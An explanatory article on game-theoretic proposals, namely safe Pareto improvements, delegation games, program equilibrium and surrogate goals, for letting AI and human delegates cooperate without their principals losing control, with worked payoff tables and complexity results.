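# Safe Pareto improvements and AI mediators: cooperation between delegated agents without loss of control by their principals

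## How delegated agents can fail their principals together

Safe Pareto improvements and mediators are proposals from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They address a problem that arises when several parties let agents act for them. The person, firm or state whose interests are at stake is the *principal*, and the human or machine that acts for it is its *delegate*. Lawyers settle disputes for companies, envoys negotiate for states, and simple programs have placed bids for eBay users for more than twenty years. AI systems are doing a growing share of this work, so they will increasingly deal with each other on behalf of different principals.

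It is a failure of *control* when a delegate misreads what its principal wants or pursues it incompetently. Even delegates that serve their principals faithfully can together produce a result that every principal regrets, which is a failure of *cooperation*. Some remedies for failed cooperation reduce the principals' control. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how delegates play a game that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, whatever the delegates would otherwise have done. A mediator is a third party that follows a rule known in advance and acts for the players who choose to let it. Supporters of both hope to achieve cooperation without reducing the principals' control.

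### Why two good delegates can crash

A *game* consists of players, a set of actions for each of them, and a payoff to each for every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that stand for preferences: a player prefers the outcome with the higher number, and values a gamble at its average. In the game of Chicken two drivers race towards each other, and each must either Dare (drive on) or Swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use the following payoffs, with the row player's first:

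| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the game represents a negotiation, a player who Dares holds out for the larger share, and a player who Swerves gives way. The crash represents the war, strike or lawsuit that follows when both sides hold out.

One outcome is a *Pareto improvement* on another if it leaves nobody worse off, and a *strict* one if it also leaves somebody better off. Each of the other three cells in the table is a strict Pareto improvement on the crash. None of those three is a Pareto improvement on another, because the payoffs in each add up to 6, so moving between them only shifts payoff from one player to the other.

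An action *strictly dominates* another if it gives its player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. In Chicken, neither action strictly dominates the other, because Dare is better against Swerve (5 rather than 3) and Swerve is better against Dare (1 rather than −9). Sauerberg and Oesterheld add a third action for the column player, Concede, which always gives that player 0 and the opponent 8. Swerve gives the column player 1 or 3, depending on the opponent's action, so it strictly dominates Concede, and a competent delegate will never choose Concede.

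A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. Chicken has two obvious ones, (Dare, Swerve) and (Swerve, Dare). In a third, each player dares with probability 1/6. Each player's average payoff is then 2⅔, and they crash one time in 36.

Suppose two principals send delegates who share their preferences exactly and reason without error. A delegate should dare if it thinks the probability that the other will dare is below 1/6, and swerve if it thinks the probability is higher. If both delegates estimate a probability below 1/6, both dare and each principal gets −9, even though each delegate reasoned correctly from its own forecast. This is the problem of *equilibrium selection*. The game has several equilibria, the players prefer different ones, and the payoffs don't determine which one to expect. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021),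 in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, make the same point about two countries that leave a territorial dispute to expert commissions. The parliaments may have every reason to trust their experts and still face a risk of war. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that in many games it is unclear which equilibrium the players should choose. One could argue that players of a symmetric game should expect the symmetric equilibrium, in which each dares at random, but they point out that games need not be symmetric and that they chose a symmetric example only for simplicity.

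The principals may fail to reach an agreement even if they talk beforehand. They could agree to toss a coin between (Dare, Swerve) and (Swerve, Dare), which is worth 3 to each. But a principal who expects its own delegate to dare and the other to swerve expects 5, and will turn the offer down. If both principals expect 5, no agreement will seem like an improvement to both, although at least one of them must be wrong. Sauerberg and Oesterheld observe that a principal who privately expects less still has a reason to claim that it expects 5, since the claim pressures the other side to swerve.

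### Separating control from cooperation

In Chicken as told so far, the delegates want just what their principals want. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, built a model that drops this assumption. In a *delegation game* each principal has one delegate, and only the delegates act. The *agent game* gives the payoffs of every combination of actions by the delegates' own objectives, and the *principal game* gives the payoffs of the same combinations to the principals. Their example has two self-driving cars that choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road:

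| | Car 2: autobahn | Car 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: autobahn** | cars 3, 3; passengers 2, 3 | cars 6, 2; passengers 3, 3 |
| **Car 1: beachfront** | cars 2, 6; passengers 4, 6 | cars 0, 0; passengers 3, 0 |

The autobahn strictly dominates the beachfront under each car's own objective, so both cars take it. The passengers get 5 in total, when they could have got 10. The loss comes partly from the first car having the wrong objective (its passenger would rather see the sea) and partly from congestion. Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each from 0 to 1, to distinguish such causes.

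*Individual alignment* compares a delegate's preferences with those of its own principal. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes nothing about what the player prefers, so the comparison has to remove such differences first. One subtracts a central value from each list of payoffs and divides the result by its overall size. Individual alignment is then one minus half the distance between the two rescaled lists:

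IAᵢ = 1 − ½ · m(ûᵢ − uᵢ)

Here ûᵢ is the rescaled list of principal *i*, uᵢ that of its delegate, and m the measure of size. Identical preferences give a distance of 0 and a score of 1, while exactly opposite preferences give a distance of 2 and a score of 0. For the cars, Sourbut and colleagues use the midpoint of the payoffs as the central value and the largest absolute value in the list as the size. Their full theory requires a stricter notion of size, but this one gives simpler numbers. If the table is read row by row, the first car's list becomes 0, 1, −⅓, −1 and its passenger's becomes −1, 0, 1, 0. The largest gap between them is 4/3, so the first car scores 1/3. The second car scores 5/6.

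*Individual capability* measures how competently a delegate responds to what the others do. A delegate scores 0 for the worst possible reply, 1 for the best, and otherwise according to where its average payoff falls between those two. In Chicken, if the opponent dares, Swerve yields 1 and Dare yields −9, so a delegate that tosses a coin averages −4 and scores 0.5. The measure is harsher than the everyday notion of competence, because a delegate that dares against a daring opponent scores 0 even if its only mistake was a reasonable forecast that turned out false. Some of what one would naturally call failures of equilibrium selection therefore count here as incompetence.

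*Collective alignment* measures how close the delegates' preferences are to those of an imaginary player who cares only about their total welfare, with more weight on delegates whose preferences are stronger. It reaches 1 only if all delegates have identical preferences. The cars score 1/3. Loyal delegates in Chicken score 5/7, which is fairly high because they agree that the crash is by far the worst outcome, even though they disagree about who should swerve.

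*Collective capability* measures how far the delegates get from the worst equilibrium towards the best total they could reach, whether through communication, promises, norms, institutions or any other means. The cars' only equilibrium gives them 6 in total and their maximum is 8, so competent cars with a collective capability of 0.5 would reach at least 7.

Even perfect control over their delegates guarantees principals very little. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, a lone defector gets 1 and the other player 0, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.99, and mutual defection gives each 0.01. Delegates with perfect individual alignment and perfect individual capability both defect, which is the game's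 only equilibrium, and their principals lose 98 per cent of the range between the worst and best conceivable welfare. Moving the payoff for mutual cooperation closer to 1 and the payoff for mutual defection closer to 0 brings the loss arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

Making the delegates' preferences more similar does not necessarily help either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a sum, and both receive the lower of the two, plus a small bonus for the player who named it and minus a small penalty for the other. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest sum allowed. As the range of possible sums grows, the players' preferences become nearly identical, since both mostly want the lower sum to be high, yet the share of welfare they lose approaches 100%. This result is stronger than the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where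 a conflict of interest could still explain the failure.

Perfect individual alignment and perfect capabilities of both kinds guarantee an outcome that cannot be improved for one principal without hurting another, but they do not guarantee the greatest total welfare for the principals. If one delegate's payoffs are on a larger scale than its principal's, a compromise that maximises the delegates' total payoff will favour that principal at the others' expense.

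Sourbut and colleagues also tested these relationships on randomly generated delegation games with about ten outcomes each. They fixed three of the measures at 0.9, moved the fourth from 0 to 1, and averaged the principals' welfare over 25 games at each step. Welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. Low collective alignment limited the principals' welfare even when the other measures were close to perfect. The general pattern held with other fixed values and in games with up to about a thousand outcomes. These results support the theory's internal logic more than any claim about real delegates, since the researchers set the capabilities themselves and no trained system chose an action. They also found alignment far easier than capability to estimate from observed play.

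### Where a trade-off could come from

These definitions don't require a trade-off between control and cooperation. Sourbut and colleagues prove that whatever values three of the measures have, the fourth can still take any value between 0 and 1, depending on the game. Any trade-off must therefore come from the tools people have for making delegates cooperate.

One such tool is to make delegates care about each other's principals. Suppose that both principals in Chicken send delegates that give equal weight to the two principals' payoffs. Each delegate now values the crash at −18 and every other outcome at 6. Swerving is as good as daring if the other delegate swerves and far better if it dares, so both swerve. By the same calculation as for the cars, collective alignment rises from 5/7 to 1, while each delegate's alignment with its own principal falls from 1 to 5/7. A selfish delegate that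 meets an altruistic one can dare and get 5 for its principal, leaving the other principal with 1. The altruistic delegate's objective rates this as highly as both swerving, because the total is still 6. A principal who expects this has good reason to send a selfish delegate instead.

Another tool is an authority that decides for everyone. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, describes implementation theory, a branch of economics in which a designer can replace a game that has bad equilibria with one that has good equilibria, and the players have to play the replacement. An authority that could order one of the drivers to swerve would end the crashes. It would also take the decision away from that driver's principal, who would have to trust the authority's choice.

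The *control–cooperation trade-off* is the claim that, with the available tools, principals can make clashes between their delegates rarer or less harmful only by accepting less faithful delegates or by giving up decisions they used to make. A better tool could therefore make the claim false.

### Promises that depend on other promises

A *conditional commitment*, a binding promise to act in a certain way if the other party has made a specified promise, looks like such a tool. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before it picks an action. He considers a program that amounts to "cooperate if your instruction equals mine,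 otherwise defect". If both players submit it, the texts match and both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the deviator gets at most 2 instead of 3. Since neither player gains by deviating, the two programs form a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which Tennenholtz calls a *program equilibrium*.

This is attractive here because the principals keep control. Neither has to care about the other or submit to a higher authority. Each only needs to see the other's instruction and know that it is binding.

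Carelessly worded promises of this kind can be incoherent. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Their solution is to let a commitment depend on the other side's *commitment* but never on the action that results. For example, a "flexible" divorce lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else. If each spouse can choose a flexible lawyer, a tough one or none, both do best to hire the flexible one.

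Matching texts letter by letter is also brittle, since two programs that behave identically but differ by a comma would defect against each other. In other designs, a program simulates its opponent and responds to the result. At each step there is a small chance of acting without simulating, so the simulations eventually end. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), the known programs of this type cannot support all the equilibria that Tennenholtz's can.

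Tennenholtz proves a *folk theorem* for program equilibrium, a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. A player's *threat point* is the most it can get when the others try to minimize its payoff. A combination of payoffs can be produced by some program equilibrium if the players can reach it through their own, possibly random, choices and it gives each of them at least its threat point. Tennenholtz's proof uses a program that contains a planned strategy for every player and a punishment for every possible deviator. If all the programs match, each plays its part of the plan. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs hold that player to its threat point.

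In this construction the players randomise separately, so in Chicken, two players who each dare half the time crash one time in four. Kalai and colleagues let players randomise jointly in two-player games where each knows the other's payoffs. Each player's commitment includes a number between 0 and 1, and the two numbers together determine the outcome of a lottery that neither player can rig. The players can therefore toss a fair coin between (Dare, Swerve) and (Swerve, Dare). The commitments are also voluntary, so either player may decline to make one and play the original game.

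The difficulty is that the theorem allows many outcomes and does not select among them. In Chicken, a player can always secure 1 by swerving, and an opponent who dares can hold it to 1, so the threat point is 1 for each. Conditional commitments can therefore sustain payoffs of 5 and 1, 1 and 5, 3 each, or even a wasteful arrangement that gives each player 1. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that agreeing on one outcome may require agreeing on how the delegates would have played without commitments, which is where the parties differ. This hardly matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since nearly everyone expects mutual defection by default and mutual cooperation is plainly better for both.

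In Chicken, two delegates can crash because their principals chose different plans. Suppose the first principal submits a program of Tennenholtz's type whose plan is (Dare, Swerve), and the second submits one whose plan is (Swerve, Dare). The programs' texts do not match, so each program treats the other player as a deviator and punishes it by playing Dare, the action that holds a player to its threat point in Chicken.

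## The case for changing what delegates are told to want

To avoid such clashes between conflicting plans, Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that principals choose a different game for their delegates to play instead of trying to agree on a plan. The delegates still decide who gives way, by whatever reasoning they would have used anyway, but in the new game a clash no longer hurts the principals.

### War without armies

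Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert in which geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain from demanding it, and each can send its military or only its leader. This gives four actions: demand with the military (DM), refrain but build up defences (RM), demand with only the leader (DL) and refrain without arming (RL). Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the Demand Game. Aliceland's payoffs come first:

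| | DM | RM | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DM** (armed demand) | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **RM** (armed restraint) | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **DL** (unarmed demand) | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** (unarmed restraint) | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries arm and demand the desert, they go to war. An armed country invades an unarmed one, which accounts for the 5s and −5s in the table. If both demand the desert without armies, there is no war and each country gets 1. The armed actions, DM and RM, each strictly dominate both unarmed ones, so competent delegates will only consider those two. This leaves the top left quarter of the table, which has the structure of Chicken, with demanding in the place of Dare.

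The parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions led by Alice and Bob. By default each parliament tells its commission to do whatever is best for the country, and war remains possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different instruction with two parts. The commissions may choose only DL or RL, and they must value the unarmed clash (DL, DL) at −3 each, as if it were a war. Alice and Bob then face this game:

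| | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the top left quarter of the original table, and only the names of the actions differ. If Alice and Bob play games with the same numbers in the same way, Alice will demand without an army exactly when she would have demanded with one, and so will Bob. Each possible result of the original game then has one counterpart in the new game, and the parliaments can compare the two by their own, unaltered payoffs:

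| Default play | New play | Countries' payoffs by default | Countries' payoffs now |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | DL, DL | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | DL, RL | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | RL, DL | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | RL, RL | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that a quarrel between two leaders in a desert has replaced war. If war would have broken out with probability *q*, each country gains 4*q* on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, for example, each side makes a demand with probability 1/4, so war breaks out with probability 1/16, and the change raises each country's average from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know *q* to see that neither country can lose from the change.

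Disarming the commissions would not be enough without the artificial dislike of a clash. If they had to leave their armies at home but kept their countries' true payoffs, an unarmed demand would strictly dominate unarmed restraint (it yields 1 rather than 0 against a demand, and 2 rather than 1 against restraint). Both would demand, and each country would get 1. Aliceland would be worse off if Bob would have backed down by default, since it would then have got 2. Fear of war made one side give way, and the instruction preserves this fear in the delegates after the threat of war is removed. A delegate with such an instruction no longer shares its principal's preferences exactly, so it scores lower on a measure like Sourbut and colleagues' individual alignment, even though it serves its principal at least as well.

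### What "safe" means

The general definition needs a little notation. Let Γ be the original game and *u* the principals' payoffs in it. A *subset game* Γˢ is a game in which each delegate may use only some of its original actions and may have entirely different goals. Π(Γ) is the outcome that the delegates would produce if their principals told them to play Γ. Then Γˢ is a *safe Pareto improvement*, or SPI, on Γ if

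u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty

for every principal. It is a strict SPI if, in addition, some principal has a positive probability of doing better. The principals' original payoffs appear on both sides, so the altered goals affect what the delegates do but not how anyone judges the result. Telling a delegate to be delighted by war would not count as an improvement.

"With certainty" is a demanding standard because the new result must be at least as good for both principals as the one it replaces in every case, not just on average. One of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples illustrates this. The delegates' serious options form a game like Chicken, in which the principal whose delegate prevails gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose each delegate would prevail half the time, so that each principal averages 2. The game also contains a pair of actions that gives both principals 3, which competent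 delegates would never choose. Ordering them to choose it would raise both averages, but whichever principal would have got 4 would get only 3. No SPI gives both principals an average of 3 in this game.

Principals may accept this drawback when they don't know how often their delegates would clash. If they knew, they could calculate what the default was worth to each of them and order a lottery that was worth more. Oesterheld and Conitzer think principals often can't realistically know this. Principals delegate because they can't or don't want to analyse the game themselves, and equilibrium selection has no generally accepted solution. The principals may therefore be unable to put probabilities on Π(Γ). Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk, where the odds are known. A principal can still compare two options under each of its theories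 about how the delegates work. If one option does at least as well under every theory, and better under some, the principal can choose it without knowing which theory is true.

The change also helps principals who are too optimistic to accept a coin toss. A parliament that is sure Alice will demand and Bob will yield expects a payoff of 2 whether the delegates play the Demand Game or its unarmed version, so it has no reason to refuse the change. The same is true of an equally confident parliament on the other side.

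### How to reason from one game to another

Nobody has to predict Π(Γ) or Π(Γˢ) to show that one is better than the other. It is enough to know how they are related. Oesterheld and Conitzer express such knowledge as an *outcome correspondence*. It consists of a rule Φ that assigns to every outcome of one game a set of outcomes of another, and it holds if the delegates' play of the second game is certain to fall in the set assigned to their play of the first:

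Γ ~Φ Γ′ means that Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

The set may contain a single outcome, as in the comparison above, or several, if one knows only roughly how the games are related. An empty set means the original outcome never occurs. A correspondence from Γ to Γ′ can also be combined with one from Γ′ to Γˢ to give a correspondence from Γ to Γˢ.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if and only if some outcome correspondence from Γ to Γˢ never makes any principal worse off. If such a correspondence exists, it follows immediately that Γˢ is an SPI. Conversely, if Γˢ is an SPI, we can construct the correspondence by assigning to each outcome of Γ every outcome of Γˢ that is at least as good for every principal. The delegates' play must obey this correspondence by the definition of an SPI. Finding SPIs therefore depends on which correspondences one is justified in believing,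 and Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on two assumptions to determine this.

The first assumption is that delegates never choose strictly dominated actions, and that removing such actions doesn't affect how they play. Removing them reduces the full Demand Game to its top left quarter. Once some actions are removed, others may become strictly dominated, and one can remove those too. The order of removal doesn't affect the final game. It can if one also removes *weakly* dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, so the assumption doesn't extend to those. Game theorists seldom dispute the elimination of strictly dominated actions, but whether it is justified depends on the setting. Delegates who meet repeatedly, or who can make binding promises of their own, might well cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation is strictly dominated. Oesterheld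 and Conitzer therefore have to assume that the delegates play once and can neither commit themselves nor delegate further.

The second assumption is that delegates play *isomorphic* games the same way, choosing corresponding actions, once all strictly dominated actions are gone. Two games are isomorphic if their actions can be paired so that each player's payoffs match after multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. The assumption connects play in the top left quarter of the Demand Game to play in the unarmed version, with DM paired with DL and RM with RL.

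A symmetric game can be isomorphic to itself in a way that moves every action. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, for example, the payoffs still match if Rock is paired with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock. If delegates had to respect every such pairing, they would have to play Paper whenever they played Rock. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this contradiction by assuming only that the delegates follow *some* pairing. They prove that if one pairing between two games makes nobody worse off, the same is true of all the others, so one needn't know which pairing the delegates follow.

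A more serious objection comes from Thomas Schelling's work on focal points, the options that people converge on because they stand out. Two people who want to meet in a city may both go to the main station, even though it has no special status in a table of payoffs. If names and circumstances influence play, two games with the same payoffs may turn out differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context belongs in the description of the game, and they limit their results to games without such context. The theorem still holds, but it applies to fewer cases, because a quarrel between two leaders is not much like a war. Alice also knows that her country would hardly mind the unarmed clash, and the scheme fails if she acts on that. Whether AI delegates would ignore such differences is an empirical question.

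The assumptions can hold even for delegates who are bad at avoiding clashes. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with delegates who own books of recommendations. Each page describes one game without dominated actions, and no two pages describe isomorphic games. To play, a delegate removes the dominated actions, finds the matching page and follows its recommendation. Such delegates satisfy both assumptions, even if Alice's book differs from Bob's and both recommend a demand on the same page. In that case, the two would always go to war in the original game and always quarrel harmlessly in the substitute.

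### Why each instruction depends on the other

If Aliceland sent Alice unarmed regardless of what Bobbesia did, Bobbesia could send its army, take 5 and leave Aliceland with −5. Bobbesia could also cheat less obviously, by disarming but telling Bob to value the unarmed clash at its true worth of 1. Demanding would then be Bob's dominant action. Alice, who still dreads a clash, would give way if she anticipated this, and Bobbesia would get 2. Each parliament must therefore make its instructions conditional on the other's, and the condition must cover the other delegate's goals as well as its permitted actions.

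Tennenholtz's programs can do this. Each parliament instructs its commission to play the substitute game if the other parliament gives the same instruction, and to play DM otherwise. A country that gives any other instruction faces an armed demand, against which it can get at most 0. Every outcome of the substitute game gives both countries at least 0, so neither gains by deviating. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every SPI can be the result of a program equilibrium in this way, as long as default play gives each principal at least its threat point on average.

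Their programs differ from Tennenholtz's in that they can also contain a command to play a given game as well as the delegate can. The principal doesn't have to know how the delegate will do this, or which side will give way. The parliaments in the Demand Game therefore need to agree only on the substitute game, and only one is worth having. Other games have several SPIs that favour different parties, so the principals again have to bargain, this time over which SPI to use.

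In practice, a country could pay its commission according to the payoffs of the substitute game, under a contract that applies only if the other country has signed a matching one. Oesterheld and Conitzer also mention software agents whose goals are written into smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that anybody can inspect. In both cases they assume that the delegate has no conflicting interests of its own, whereas most of the economic literature on principals and agents deals with such conflicts.

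Changing preferences for strategic reasons is an older idea. Amartya Sen in 1974 and Werner Raub in 1990 considered players in the Prisoner's Dilemma who adopt a preference for cooperating if the other player cooperates. If both adopt it, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. In that approach, the new preference is itself the commitment, and everyone knows what would have happened without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead rely on conditional instructions for commitment and use the new preferences to reproduce a conflict whose result nobody can predict.

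### When only one principal can change its delegate

An SPI can also work if only one principal changes anything. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Complicated Temptation Game, two principals each deploy a robot. Both robots choose between Project 1 and Project 2 and work better on the same one, but they share a resource. The first robot can try to steal the resource (T) or refrain (R), and the second can control access to it tightly (C) or leave it free (F). In the payoffs of the 2021 draft, the first principal prefers Project 2 and the second prefers Project 1:

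| | C1 | C2 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** (steal) | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **T2** (steal) | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **R1** (refrain) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| **R2** (refrain) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

For the first robot, stealing strictly dominates refraining. Once refraining is ruled out, controlling access to the resource strictly dominates free access for the second robot. This leaves the top left quarter, where the robots may still fail to choose the same project. Both principals would gain if the second robot could rely on the first not to steal, because it could then stop guarding the resource.

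But a promise not to steal would also change the contest over the projects. By default, the first robot should choose Project 2 if it thinks there is at least a 1/4 chance that the other robot will too. If it refrained from stealing and kept its principal's true payoffs, this threshold would rise to 1/3, because Project 1 would now yield a safe 3. The first principal might fear that its robot would give way more often. With different payoffs, the second principal would have reason to worry instead.

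The remedy is to give the first robot new goals as well. Its principal restricts it to R1 and R2 and tells it to value each combination of projects as it would have under theft and control: 2 for (R1, F1), 1 for each mismatch and 4 for (R2, F2). The second robot keeps its actions and goals. It sees that the first can no longer steal, and free access now strictly dominates control. The remaining game has the same structure as the original contest, since the first robot's payoffs are the same and the second's are all exactly 1 higher. The robots therefore choose the same projects as they would have originally, and both principals are better off. If both robots would have worked on Project 1, the principals' payoffs rise from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5.

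A principal that alone has the power to commit could be greedier. It could order its robot to play R2, expecting the other robot to reply with F2, which gives the first principal 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this analysis is right in many situations, but they doubt that the other side will always choose its best reply. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the second player will accept even a tiny share, but in experiments people often end up with an equal split. A sense of fairness or a reputation to protect may commit people to punishing those who exploit them. A unilateral SPI gives them no reason to punish, because it leaves them at least as well off as before. Being known as someone who accepts such offers is also an advantage.

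### Surrogate goals and the rate of concessions

The first version of the idea was also unilateral and concerned extortion. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in 2016 in unpublished work at that research organisation, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. Baumann (2017) published the first account, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, and coined the term *surrogate goal*.

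In Baumann's example, Alice cares about money and even more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays. She therefore adopts a surrogate goal, which is otherwise pointless. She now cares intensely that nobody creates a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Bob then threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, so the surrogate goal doesn't protect her money. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a sphere and she stays alive. Baumann expects surrogate goals to suit AI systems better than people, who can't easily choose what to care about.

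The new goal must replace the old one as the target of Bob's threats without interfering with what else Alice wants to do. She can choose an object so rare that she never encounters it outside a threat, or arrange to care about it only when someone threatens her. The second option requires a reliable way to tell threats from offers of trade, which Baumann considers difficult. The goal must also be separate from what she already values. A surrogate goal of preventing murder would be useless, since Bob could target both goals with a single death threat. It also helps if Alice considers larger spheres worse, because a threatener who wants to raise the stakes will then threaten to make a larger sphere instead of adding a threat to her life.

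Baumann wants Alice's delegate to yield to threats against the sphere exactly as often as it would have yielded to equally credible threats against what Alice really cares about. This requirement is called *concession equivalence*. For example, suppose that Bob demands 10, that he would lose 5 and Alice would lose 100 if he carried out his threat, and that Alice's delegate yields 60 per cent of the time. On average Bob gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, and Alice loses 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46. If the delegate yields equally often to threats against the sphere, and Bob would also lose 5 by carrying those out, he still gains 4 on average, while Alice's loss falls to 6.

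If the delegate yielded to threats against the sphere 80 per cent of the time, Bob would gain 7 on average, and he would have reason to make more threats and larger demands. If it yielded only 40 per cent of the time, he would gain 1 and do better to go back to threatening Alice's life. For every demand Bob could make, the delegate must be as likely to yield to a threat against the sphere as to one against Alice's life. If it would have met a demand for 20 only a quarter of the time when her life was at stake, it must do the same for the sphere. Bob's average gain from demanding 20 is then 1.25 with either target, and 10 remains the better demand. Under concession equivalence, he gains nothing by asking for more than he would have asked for anyway.

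Baumann calls a change that leaves threats as attractive as before *threatener-neutral*. A change that made threats less attractive could give threateners a motive to punish Alice for adopting it, and they would target her original goals. Exact neutrality is hard to achieve because the surrogate may be easier to threaten than the real goal. The law forbids murder but not making platinum spheres, and a new mining technique could make platinum cheap. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate whose vulnerability rises and falls with that of the real goal.

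The Demand Game works the same way. The unarmed clash replaces war, just as the sphere replaces Alice's death. The assumption about isomorphic games guarantees concession equivalence, because a delegate that plays RL exactly when it would have played RM concedes exactly as often as before.

Surrogate goals raise two difficulties that don't appear in the Demand Game. The first is that Bob has to believe that Alice's goals have changed. If he doesn't, he will threaten her life as before, though Baumann notes that she still values her life and so is no worse off than without the surrogate. The second, raised by Yudkowsky, is that an agent that truly dreads the sphere has a reason to deflect threats against it by adopting yet another surrogate, or to drop the goal. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals, but he admits that this may not be satisfactory. He sees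 no difficulty for agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, which choose the best overall policy in advance and stick to it. Such an agent could treat threats against the sphere as serious without coming to care about the sphere.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) makes a broader argument for surrogate goals, which is that they leave each party's concessions unchanged when they work as intended. Most other schemes for reducing conflict affect how hard a party bargains. If the party demands more, incompatible demands become more likely, and if it demands less, others can exploit it. Unlike the standard solutions of bargaining theory, surrogate goals also don't require the parties to agree on what division would be fair. The argument leaves open whether the mere prospect of an SPI would tempt the parties to raise their demands beforehand, which is the sceptics'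 main concern.

### How hard it is to find an SPI

To look for an SPI using the two assumptions, one first removes all strictly dominated actions, which a computer can do quickly. One then tries to match each remaining action with a different original action so that every outcome maps to one at least as good for every principal. In the Demand Game, each player has two remaining actions and four original actions to match them with, which gives 12 possible matchings per player and 144 combinations in total.

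Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI derivable in this way is *NP-complete*, even with two players and even if only one of them may change its delegate. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In practice, the difficulty depends mainly on how many actions remain after the dominated ones are removed. With *m* actions across all players, of which *l* remain, the work grows no faster than *m* to the power of *l*. If two players have 20 actions each and three remain for each, there are about 47 million matchings, which a computer can try. If ten remain for each, there are more than 10²³. These figures also assume that the whole payoff table is written out. Oesterheld and Conitzer suspect that the problem is harder still for games described more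 compactly, as most real negotiations would have to be.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the idea beyond delegation. Someone chooses which of several games other people will play, and may want to favour one player, all of them or herself. For example, she may choose between an ordinary game of Chicken and a version in which every payoff is doubled and then increased by 4. She can't predict who will swerve in either, but if the players behave alike in both, the second version is better for both of them. The same reasoning could help designers of auctions or voting rules compare designs that have several equilibria, which the usual methods compare only by their best or worst equilibrium.

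The paper represents such problems as *binary constraint structures*. Each game is a variable, the game's possible outcomes are the variable's possible values, and each assumption about how two games are related is a constraint on a pair of variables. An assignment gives every game an outcome, so it is a complete hypothesis about how people would play all the games. One game is a *safe improvement* on another if its outcome is at least as good, by whatever standard the chooser adopts, in every assignment that satisfies all the constraints. If the standard is Pareto improvement, the game is a safe Pareto improvement on the other.

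In this general form the problem is *co-NP-complete*, even for an explicit list of games. A negative answer is easy to check, because a single hypothesis that satisfies the constraints and makes the new game worse refutes the claim. Step-by-step reasoning, which chains two correspondences or combines two that link the same games, is fast but can miss improvements that follow from the assumptions.

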